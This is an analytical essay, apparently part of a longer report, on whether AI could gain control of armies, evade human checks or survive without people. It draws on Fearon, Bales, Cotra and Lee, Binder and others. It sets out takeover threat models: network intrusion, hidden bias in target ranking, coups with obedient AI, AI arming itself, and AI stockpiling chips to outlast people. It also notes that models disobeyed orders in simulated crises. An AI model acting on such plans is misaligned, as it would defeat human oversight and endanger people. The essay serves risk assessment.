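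American forces use the satellite navigation system GPS to steer ships, aircraft and bombs. It is very hard to remove, and they would fight much worse without it, but it plays no part in setting their aims or deciding where they go. Even this dependence is partly reversible. The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars around 2006 and brought the lessons back about ten years later, partly out of concern about attacks on GPS.

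| Meaning of control | What would show it | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying out orders | AI does military tasks that people assign | Strong |
| Shaping options | Commanders choose differently because of AI's proposals | Some, including the Minab strike |
| Impossible to remove | The army could not function without it | Weak for any one model, stronger for AI as a whole |
| Setting the aims | AI pursues a military aim that no person gave it | None in military use |

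Minab is the clearest case of AI shaping options, if Bloomberg's sources are right about Maven's role. But a staff officer with an out-of-date map has the same kind of influence without controlling the army.

Some models disobeyed orders in Rongwu Xu's simulated crises, so armies can't assume that AI will obey. This falls far short of an AI system using an army for its own ends. In a footnote to a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller writes that, at least in the near term, AI is unlikely to take control of armed forces on a large scale and start wars by itself, and that this outcome is avoidable. Mueller gives no argument for this and assumes that AI capable of improving itself will not appear before the 2030s.

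### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over Claude shows who can change or withdraw a model that an army uses. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early March, days after the Iran campaign began with Claude's help, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain.

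The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) explains that one of the laws, from 2018, lets a company challenge such a decision directly in the federal appeals court in Washington. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing there in May, the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer answered that a government that distrusted the model could simply stop buying it. Two of the three judges asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

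In August a federal court in California ruled that the other designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation it was reviewing by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

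A supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests, change it in the next version or end the contract. An army can bring in other suppliers, as the Pentagon had done by May, so it can replace a model within months, even one it has just used in a war. But the new suppliers also provide AI, so the evidence that armies depend on AI as a whole is stronger than the evidence that they depend on any one model.

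The dispute over Claude was between people, and Claude had no say in the outcome. A government so unwilling to share control with a supplier also has every reason to keep control from the software. But it can only resist influence that it notices, and a slight bias in how a model ranks targets would be much harder to find than the two exceptions Anthropic stated openly.

### How AI could gain more control

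An army could come to depend on AI gradually, without any hostile act. Each new use of AI saves time, and officers who have never planned an operation without it may be unable to judge its plans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that leaders who fail to recognise AI's limits may rely on it too much, including in a crisis. After enough years, an army that switched it off could lose the next war. Such dependence can make AI impossible to remove, but it doesn't give AI any aims. An army that could neither understand its software nor do without it might end up under nobody's control, which would still be a form of disempowerment.

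AI could also gain control by breaking into military networks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. However, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. Breaking into a network is also easier than commanding an army through it. An intruder needs to succeed only once to cut off a commander's communications, but to replace the commander it would have to keep thousands of people accepting its orders while the real commander tried to reach them.

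In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, the political scientist James Fearon expects better hacking to make armies less confident in complicated operations, because they could not tell sabotage from an ordinary fault. If this affected both sides equally, it might make them slightly less willing to start wars. But if one side could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's networks, its conventional forces would become much stronger, at least for a time.

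### Coups with obedient machines

A small group of people could use AI forces to seize power for themselves. Plotters have always needed many others to carry out their orders. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI could remove this protection by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler needs. Suppose a plot requires n people, each with a 5 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, then:

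chance that nobody refuses = 0.95ⁿ

If each person a plot needs has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, a plot that needs 100 people has about a 0.6 per cent chance that nobody refuses. If obedient machines replace 90 of them, the chance rises to about 60 per cent. Real soldiers do not decide independently. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, that they mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win. This makes refusal less reliable than the calculation implies, but plotters still have to convince soldiers that the coup is succeeding, which they would not have to do with obedient machines.

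*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how people could use AI to stage a coup. The risks it describes are AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that inspectors fail to find, and a few people having sole access to the most capable AI. The plotters might be heads of state, military officials or the leaders of an AI company.

One remedy is to build military AI that refuses unlawful orders. But this conflicts with the simplest way to stop AI from setting its own aims, which is to make it do whatever its commander says. Complete obedience keeps the software from acting against the army, but it also lets a commander use the software against the country. Somebody also has to decide which orders the software will refuse, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over a version of that question.

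A coup carried out with AI would move the ability to decide what happens from most people to a few. Such coups are a serious danger, but because people would still be in charge, they don't support the claim that humanity would lose control to machines. They could lead to that loss of control later, if the new rulers had got rid of everyone who might have kept a check on their AI.

### AI that seeks weapons for its own goals

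AI might seek military power for itself. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that AI systems with very different goals would share a drive to militarise. This extends the older theory about self-protection that Estep discusses. A system could protect itself from rival AI systems by fighting them, physically or through software, or by improving its bargaining position. The dangers would include blackmail and the use of nuclear weapons against rival AI systems. On this view, even a benevolent AI could become a dangerous military one.

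Turchin and Denkenberger add that the strength of an AI system's drive to arm depends on how fast it improves compared with its rivals and on how many rivals it has. A system with several near-equals would plausibly have the most reason to arm. They also expect this drive to merge with national defence. They argue that a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that came out of a defence programme would improve faster but have distorted values. It would not need to capture an army if a defence ministry was already building one for it.

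Rendall and colleagues describe a similar trap between AI and people. People may fear that an AI system is about to gain an advantage over them, and the system may expect them to shut it down. Each side then has a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

These arguments show why a system with lasting goals might seek weapons, but not that it always would. Acquiring weapons attracts attention, and a weak system that gets caught is worse off than one that stayed harmless. A system with only a short-term goal, such as finishing tonight's fuel schedule, has no use for an army. Today's models mostly behave like this, so seeking weapons is the most speculative of the ways AI might gain control.

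### Incompatible systems, rival forces and ground crews

Gaining control of one military network would not bring control of the rest. Armed forces buy equipment from many companies over decades, and much of it cannot exchange data. The two American stealth fighters, the F-22 and the F-35, use different radio links, and in a 2021 test the US military flew a U-2 spy plane to translate between them. Armies are working to fix such incompatibilities, but each fix also removes a barrier to an intruder. The Pentagon replaced older systems with Maven, and NATO bought a version of it in 2025, so a flaw in Maven could now affect several allied armies.

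Other countries' forces are a stronger obstacle. An AI system that took over one army would still face the others and whatever AI they used. This protection would fail if rival AI systems cooperated against people, but there is little evidence of such cooperation so far.

Armies also need people to fuel, arm and repair their machines. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2011 that the US Air Force needed 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, more than it needed for a piloted fighter. If those people stopped work, the drone would soon have to land. But they would stop only if they knew something was wrong, and an order that arrived through the usual system in the usual form would look legitimate. A warehouse of small drones that each fly once also needs far less upkeep than a Predator, so ground crews will have less power to stop a war as armies buy more of these small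 drones.

### Who decides on a nuclear launch

Of all military systems, governments have tried hardest to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In the United States only the president can order their use, and at least two officers must act together to launch a missile. Each British prime minister writes letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An intruder could not change those letters through a computer network.

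In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. This leaves a large gap, because CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes Russia as one of the three leading powers, with the United States and China, in an increasingly volatile nuclear order.

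The agreement between Biden and Xi covers the decision, while the 2022 pledge also covers the information behind it. That information matters because a leader may have only minutes to respond to a warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. A president who had to rely on AI's account of an attack would still make the decision, but AI would have shaped the options.

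The Soviet Union went some way towards automating the decision. Its Perimeter system, which people often call the "dead hand", came into service in 1985. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), it worked in these steps:

1. Leaders switched the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the military leadership.
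4. If there had been explosions and the leaders were silent, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers went ahead, rockets would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles.

Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of the dead hand but decided against it. The system is therefore a stronger precedent for letting machines decide when authority passes to someone else than for letting them decide to launch. Rendall and colleagues still doubt that every nuclear power would keep people in charge, and they think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A leader who expects an enemy's first strike to destroy the command bunker has a reason to arrange retaliation that needs no further orders.

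### Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence

Fearon doubts that any AI would let one country conquer another that has nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even North Korea can deter an invasion by countries with vastly larger economies. To change that, an attacker would have to destroy all the weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence. Suppose a country has 200 submarines, mobile launchers and storage sites, and each attack on one of them succeeds with probability p. If the attacks are independent, then:

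chance of destroying all 200 = p²⁰⁰

An attacker whose strikes each had a 99 per cent chance of success would have only a 13 per cent chance of destroying every launcher, and on average two would survive. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, it could fail no more than about once in 3,900 strikes. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender can also add decoys or move its launchers at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a country could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

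The attacks would not be independent if all 200 sites shared a weakness. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers it possible that superintelligence could disable an enemy's command systems and overwhelm every other defence. Fearon replies that command systems would be disabled only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He also recommends isolating command systems from outside networks much more strictly. The Modern War Institute paper quotes a comparison with the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs, but local allies made up most of the force that took the Aztec capital in 1521, so the conquistadors' success did not rest on technology alone.

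Fearon allows one large exception, for AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He is not sure that anything could be done in that case, though he considers mass mind control fanciful. Ordinary persuasion is more realistic. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hackenburg and others in which AI systems were more persuasive than human experts, though changing people's opinions in an experiment is much easier than getting an officer to commit treason.

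Rendall and colleagues make two main replies to Fearon. One is that states might act on a fear of being disarmed, even a mistaken one, and become quick to fire in a crisis. This is a strong point, because some of Fearon's own countermeasures for protecting a nuclear deterrent from AI would give machines more control over it. He mentions missiles that need no contact with their commanders after launch, which he admits would be dangerous, and Russia's Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear torpedo.

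Their other reply is that people may be unable to foresee what a superintelligence could do, just as gorillas could not foresee how people might defeat them. Fearon complains that nobody can usefully define something we cannot yet conceive of, but they answer that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. The possibility of unforeseen abilities is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would hold. But if nobody can tell what a superintelligence could do, nobody can conclude that it would succeed either. Fearon's point about bounds still helps, because even a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics and work with limited information.

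Fearon's argument is about states that use AI against other states, and he says he has no considered view on AI that acts for itself. A missile aimed at a foreign capital would do little to deter AI that runs in a government's own data centres, and to destroy those the government would have to attack its own country. Human control of nuclear weapons therefore makes it harder for one AI-run army to conquer the world, but it helps a government much less against AI inside its own army.

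### How much power disempowerment requires

Even if AI systems acquired great power, people would not necessarily lose theirs. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes "power-to", the ability to achieve things, from "power-over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures a cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. The usual argument that AI will seek power concerns power-to, so it does not by itself show that people would lose power.

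Armed force comes closer than most things to being power over other people, because armies exist largely to make people do what they otherwise would not. But an AI system that carries out a general's orders is exercising the general's power. The power would belong to the AI only if it could use the army against the general's wishes.

Bales describes three ways people could lose out: domination, in which AI has illegitimate power over them; incapacitation, in which they can no longer get food and shelter or build good lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. He thinks potential domination is fairly easy to show if very capable AI systems run crucial military and economic systems and use them to gain wealth, technology and political power. The AI systems could then control people, just as a dictator who never gives an order still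 could, but it is harder to show that they would.

AI would have a motive to control people only in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower them but weak enough to need their work or fear their resistance. An AI-run army that relied on human mechanics and faced other countries' missiles would be in that zone. The obstacles that make a takeover difficult would therefore also give AI a reason to attempt one. AI too powerful to need or fear people could still harm them by taking the resources they live on, without controlling them.

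Within the zone, force would also have to work better than trade. War is expensive and uncertain, and people could fight back with their own AI or ally with one AI system against another, so an AI system might do better by paying the mechanics. Controlling an army makes force easier to use, which strengthens the case for a takeover, but a takeover would be safe for the AI system only if the other armies were defeated or cooperated.

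The most extreme outcomes depend on what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales and can always use more resources. Ranking a list of targets by midnight is a narrow goal, but keeping a country safe from every future enemy is a much broader one, because the country could always be made safer. Armies could therefore give AI dangerous goals without meaning to, although they can also set limits and deadlines, as they do for human commanders.

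Bales lists ten claims that matter for radical disempowerment and notes that not all of them have to be true. Military delegation directly supports the claim that people will voluntarily hand over substantial power. The contests with human pilots give some support to another, that AI will be much more capable at relevant tasks. But military evidence does little to show whether AI systems will have broad goals, whether people will be able to make those goals safe, or whether force will serve the systems better than cooperation. Bales concludes that the case for disempowerment is fairly strong if AI is as powerful and ambitious as Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expect, and notably weaker if it is not. Since he wrote, evidence that AI can be very capable and numerous has grown much faster than evidence that it has such ambitions.

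Bales also considers a future in which people keep destructive weapons that could survive a first attack. Even a selfish AI might then leave them the Earth and take the rest of the galaxy, because fighting for one planet would not be worth the risk. People could live well there but would be disenfranchised, with almost no say in what happened elsewhere. Their weapons would protect them from extinction only while they could still destroy something the AI valued too much to risk.

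## What AI needs people and infrastructure for

People have leverage over AI besides weapons, because AI runs on machines that people power, cool, repair and replace. If everyone stopped work tomorrow, most large data centres would probably shut down within days. The chips could last for years, so AI's survival would then depend on whether it could supply its own electricity and do its own repairs.

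### From the data centre to the quartz mine

A data centre is a building full of computers. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 report by the state legislature's auditors, says that a large one can need 100 megawatts or more, about ten times as much as a town of 10,000 people. Technicians, electricians and network engineers keep it working. According to George Mason University (2026), building a site takes up to about 1,500 people and running it takes about 50. A data centre therefore depends much more on people who work elsewhere.

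Cooling is the most urgent need. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and densely packed AI chips overheat within minutes if the pumps or fans stop. During a heatwave in July 2022, cooling failures forced Google and Oracle to shut down equipment in their London data centres until engineers repaired the cooling systems.

The electricity grid also needs constant attention, because supply has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls handle small changes, but people deal with many of the larger faults. On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed in the control room of an Ohio utility, and the operators did not realise they were losing power lines. About two hours later, a cascade of failures cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Nobody has tested how long a national grid would run unattended. It might run for days if nothing important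 broke, and fuel would limit it after that. Coal plants usually store enough for weeks or months, but most gas plants depend on a steady supply by pipeline.

When the grid fails, batteries power a data centre for a few minutes while its diesel generators start. According to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*, the generators can run for up to 96 hours on fuel stored on site. The trade magazine Mission Critical reported that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires enough fuel for at least 12 hours. When the stored fuel runs out, people have to deliver more. One Amazon data centre in Virginia has 93 generators of 2.5 megawatts each. At full power they would burn roughly 1.4 million litres of diesel a day, or about 40 tanker loads.

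Chips wear out much more slowly. Meta reported in 2024 that it recorded 148 faulty chips and 72 faults in chips' memory during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. If all those faults had been permanent, about 9 per cent of the chips would fail each year:

share of chips still working after t years = 0.91ᵗ

Half would still work after seven years, which roughly fits AI Impacts' figure of five to seven years for working life. AI would lose copies gradually, as long as it still had power.

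A broken transformer could stop a whole site sooner. Large transformers change the voltage of electricity on its way from power stations to users. They often last for decades, but the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in 2025 that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a new one. That was the wait with workers in the factories. Without them, the only replacements would be existing spares.

Chip production has the longest chain of suppliers. Globaïa, which maps the physical supply chain behind AI, lists 109 stages and counts 32 at which a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Much of the pure quartz for the crucibles used to melt silicon comes from one small town in North Carolina, where a hurricane stopped mining in 2024. If chip production ended, existing chips would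 keep working, but the rapid growth in the number of AI systems would stop.

Restarting a chip factory takes knowledge that nobody has fully written down. In a debate with Ajeya Cotra (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*), the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He says the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

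### Whether killing everyone would doom AI

*A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an essay from AI Impacts about transformative AI (TAI), uses this dependence to challenge some predictions of extinction. It responds to Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone on Earth drops dead in the same second. The essay argues that AI would not win such a conflict either, because the power plants and chip factories would stop too. AI that killed everyone without first securing its own supplies would risk destroying itself.

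One objection is that AI could learn to do all the work itself. According to the essay, this is possible, but AI could not be confident of its skills without trying them out. Giving robots perfect hands would not guarantee those skills, since most people have hands that work perfectly well and still find skilled trades hard to learn.

AI could practise beforehand, but according to the essay, people would probably notice. It is much easier to see that an AI system is making chips or running a power grid than that it is lying about its goals. This objection works against secret practice, but AI may not need secrecy. A chip company that could automate its factory would have good commercial reasons to do so, and might advertise the result. AI could then practise every step in public, with its owners paying for it.

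Another objection is that AI could persuade or force skilled people to help until it no longer needed them. The essay answers that AI would have to win over all the relevant people, who live in many countries and may hold very different beliefs, which is harder than persuading a small group it chose. But these people already keep AI running because employers pay them to. AI would not have to win over an electrician in Taiwan if the electrician's employer kept paying. This weakens the essay's reply but not its main conclusion, because AI that relies on workers has a reason to keep them alive.

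The essay also considers AI that does not care whether it survives. But Yudkowsky's scenario assumes AI with long-term goals, which it would have to survive to pursue. AI without such goals would have less reason to kill everyone. The essay does not rule out AI that would kill everyone and destroy itself, since some people commit murder-suicide.

A reader complained on the AI Impacts blog that the essay never considers how an AI would try to solve these problems, and so misses obvious partial solutions. The complaint is fair, because an AI preparing to outlive people could stockpile spare chips, run them cool so they last longer, switch to smaller models and avoid relying on the grid.

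AI researchers have debated an extreme version of this online. Suppose everyone dies, but one AI system as clever as a great scientist survives on a computer connected to solar panels, with two robots it can control. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty buildings and build more robots out of scrap. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts. An ordinary 400-watt panel averages perhaps 70 watts over a full day, so the server would need about 140 panels, plus batteries. Solar panels can last 30 years, which would give the AI a long time to relearn how to make chips.

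So AI might survive the loss of the grid. But the two robots would have to repair each other from the first week, without help from people or parts from a factory. The essay's argument depends more on whether robots can do that than on how long the diesel lasts.

Two other readers doubted that AI would make the mistake the essay describes. One argued that any AI able to kill everyone at once would probably have secured its independence already. The other expected AI to keep some people around, possibly for generations, because that would take the fewest resources. A third worried about a less capable system, such as a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 program that a user told to destroy humanity. Such a system might do enormous damage while imitating a film villain. Its dependence on people would not deter it if it discovered only later that nobody was left to fix its servers.

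### What self-sufficient AI would require

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra proposed watching for a self-sufficient AI population, which could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Such a population, she wrote, would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house its chips. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods it would need to replace scarce materials and cope with its own pollution.

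AI would have to be doing this work already, or be able to take it over before the machines broke down. A model that could in principle run a power station might still fail if people had always done the job and too few robots were nearby. Cotra expects AI to be put to work soon after it becomes capable, because AI companies and their suppliers would rush to automate.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and more likely than not will arrive within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance in the next 20 and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Much of the difference comes from their views on what holds robots back.

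Cotra thinks robots are limited mainly by poor control, which better AI would fix. The history of remote-controlled machines supports her, since crude mechanical hands can evidently do skilled work when a capable operator directs them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that operators have handled radioactive material with mechanical arms since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery.

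Lee thinks robot bodies are a serious obstacle too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body can work for decades and heal its cuts, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Remote-controlled arms don't remove this obstacle, because people maintain them.

They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Cotra expects companies to train AI on the work of chip-factory staff because it would be profitable, and expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Lee suspects that many routine tasks in these factories are already automated, leaving workers to handle the unusual faults. If so, the last few jobs would be the hardest to automate, and the savings on wages might not justify the effort. A severe chip shortage would strengthen the incentive to automate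 if a lack of staff were preventing companies from opening more factories.

AI might also do without ordinary robots by designing tiny self-copying machines, partly based on biology. Cotra takes this possibility seriously, while Lee thinks such machines could take decades to develop.

### Robots and automated factories in 2026

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly output had been growing since 2022:

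| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |

Despite the growth in humanoids, most of them cannot do much useful work, and customers buy them mainly for research or publicity. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a "reality gap", in which models trained in simulation do not behave as intended in the physical world. It adds that robot hardware has been slow to catch up with the models.

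The robot company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over 11 months. They worked about 1,250 hours in total, roughly what a full-time worker does in eight months, and their forearms failed more often than any other part. The work was useful, but it was one repetitive task in a plant that people run.

Reliability has a large effect on how many robots are available:

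working robots = robots made per year × average working life in years

If factories made 10 million humanoids a year and each lasted two years, about 20 million would be working at any time. If each lasted a week and nobody could repair it, there would be only about 190,000.

Specialised machines do better. The Japanese company Fanuc has a factory in which robots make parts for other robots and can work for up to 30 days without supervision. People still bring in supplies, maintain the machines and handle what the robots cannot. Chip factories are also highly automated, and overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines, but TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, employs more than 80,000 people. Lee expects this pattern to continue, with specialised robots doing 95 to 99 per cent of a job and a person doing the rest.

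Even if humanoid robots could do most manual work, factories could not immediately mass-produce them. Denain and Rivière find that the scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six of one kind, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. Making 10 million humanoids a year would also take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

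If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. These figures assume that people still manage and staff the factories, and they leave out how much capable robots could help build more robots.

### How fast a robot economy could grow

Binder estimates how fast production could grow once robots do all the work. He uses Leontief's input–output method from the 1930s, which tabulates what each industry buys from every other. An aluminium smelter, for example, needs electricity, ore and machinery, and the makers of that machinery need aluminium. He applies the method to American data on 402 industries to calculate the fastest rate at which they could all expand together if they also made their own robot workers. Output would double in about a year, or in somewhat under two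 years with construction delays.

Today's economy grows much more slowly than a robot economy could, because a new factory is of little use without people to staff it. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce. A robot economy could invest nearly all its output in more machines and robots. Binder finds that even if it reinvested only half, its output would double every 20 months.

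The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that building new machines takes the tools of an entire economy, so AI that wrote software a million times faster would soon have to wait for hardware and energy. Binder's estimate largely answers this common objection to forecasts of explosive growth, because it counts the hardware and energy that each industry needs. But the estimate assumes AI that can already do every necessary job, so it is not evidence against Lee's view that such AI is decades away.

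Growth would also be slower at first, because there are few useful robots today and not enough machine tools to make many more. Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. In the meantime, factories might hire more people, because investors would be competing to build robots and robots could not yet build themselves.

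Some tasks might be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone who had lost other jobs could do that one. Lee's account suggests that this would be difficult, because the remaining tasks would be scattered among mines, forests and telephone poles all over the world. A former accountant in London, for example, would be far from a copper mine in Chile and untrained for the work there.

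Other researchers expect growth to accelerate. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay from the research group Forethought, estimates that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year, the number of robots would be doubling every week after about two years in the fastest case and about ten in the slowest. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits natural resources would set. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories that can copy themselves, and finally builds things atom by atom.

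A reader of the Forethought essay objected that the energy from solar panels limits how fast a solar-powered factory can copy itself. The size of this limit is easy to estimate. A panel typically takes about a year to generate as much energy as people used to make it. If all of a factory's electricity went into making more panels, then:

shortest doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time ≈ 8 months

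To double every week, the factory would need panels that generated the energy used to make them in about ten days. Fossil fuels could speed up growth for a while, but weekly doubling, unlike yearly doubling, would eventually require far better energy technology.

### What people's work protects them from

The need for human labour is a good reason to doubt that AI would try to exterminate people soon. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, reaches a similar conclusion in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He argues that AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would need the last because it would still have to kill the remaining survivors after society had collapsed.

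This protection may be temporary. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that once people had lost control they would probably never regain it, so AI could wait as long as necessary for robots to take over the remaining work. People might build those robots for their own reasons.

AI's dependence on people does much less to protect their jobs. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people, around 1 per cent of the world's workers, sustain today's AI. The true number is larger, because those people need food, housing and doctors. Even so, a company can replace its accountants with AI while still hiring electricians.

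Being necessary also doesn't give workers control. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, enslaved people made up nearly nine-tenths of the population and did almost all the work. The planters depended on them for their way of life, but kept them enslaved for about a century. The uprising that began in 1791 ended slavery there and created Haiti, so the workers did have power, but they had to act together to use it. People who wanted to cut off AI would also have to act together, and if they did it by shutting down the grid, they would lose their own electricity.

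AI could therefore rule while people still did much of the physical work. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and directs workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would not put up with it.

Workers' power would also depend on how many of them AI needs. If it needs tens of millions, it has to keep a large part of the economy working and risks a strike by people it cannot easily watch or replace. If it needs only a few thousand, it could manage with a small group of people it had bribed or threatened, or who had joined it willingly. Cotra wants researchers to map every stage of AI production and track the number of workers needed as it falls. She expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody can tell whether AI could manage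 without the remaining workers.

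## Whether people could survive and resist without infrastructure

People also depend on power stations, but unlike AI they can survive without them. Human bodies get their energy from food, heal their own wounds and reproduce without factories. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and the first public power stations opened in 1882, so people have lived without mains electricity for more than 99.9 per cent of their history. Roughly 700 million people still have none at home. If a conflict wrecked the world's infrastructure, most AI would stop within days or weeks for lack of power, while some people would carry on farming, fishing and having children. On this view, AI could never safely start such a conflict, because people would outlast it and could keep fighting from the countryside.

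The objection is a strong argument that the species would survive. It offers much less reassurance to any particular person alive today, because farming without machines feeds fewer people. It also assumes that both sides lose the same infrastructure. AI that could keep its own power stations running while it cut off the towns would not have to endure the same losses as people.

### Farming without fuel, fertiliser and electricity

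Before farming began, about 12,000 years ago, the world held between 1 and 10 million people. In 1800, when steam engines were still rare and nobody had synthetic fertiliser, it held about a billion. If people today could grow only as much food as farmers did in 1800, about seven in eight would die. They could probably grow more, since farmers now crop three to four times as much land and use more productive varieties.

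In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated how a worldwide loss of electricity would affect harvests. They fitted a statistical model to maps of wheat, maize, rice and soybean yields, relating each place's yield to its climate, soil, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. Then they changed the inputs to match a world without industry. In the first year of this scenario, farmers still have stored diesel but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, and electric irrigation pumps stop at once. From the second year, farmers have no fuel, manufactured fertiliser or pesticides, and rely on cattle to pull ploughs and provide manure.

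Average yields fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, depending on the crop, and by 35 to 48 per cent after that. Africa loses the least because its farmers use the fewest industrial inputs. Parts of central Europe lose up to 75 per cent. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, was an average fall of 60 per cent.

Moersdorf and colleagues expect the true losses to be larger than their model predicts. The model leaves out seed supply, though most maize farmers buy hybrid seed from large companies every year because saved seed grows poorly. It also assumes one working animal for every five hectares, or about 300 million trained cattle for the world's 1.5 billion hectares of cropland. The world has more than a billion cattle, but few have ever pulled a plough. The model also predicts that rice yields would rise by over 10 per cent without pesticides, which suggests faults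 in the data.

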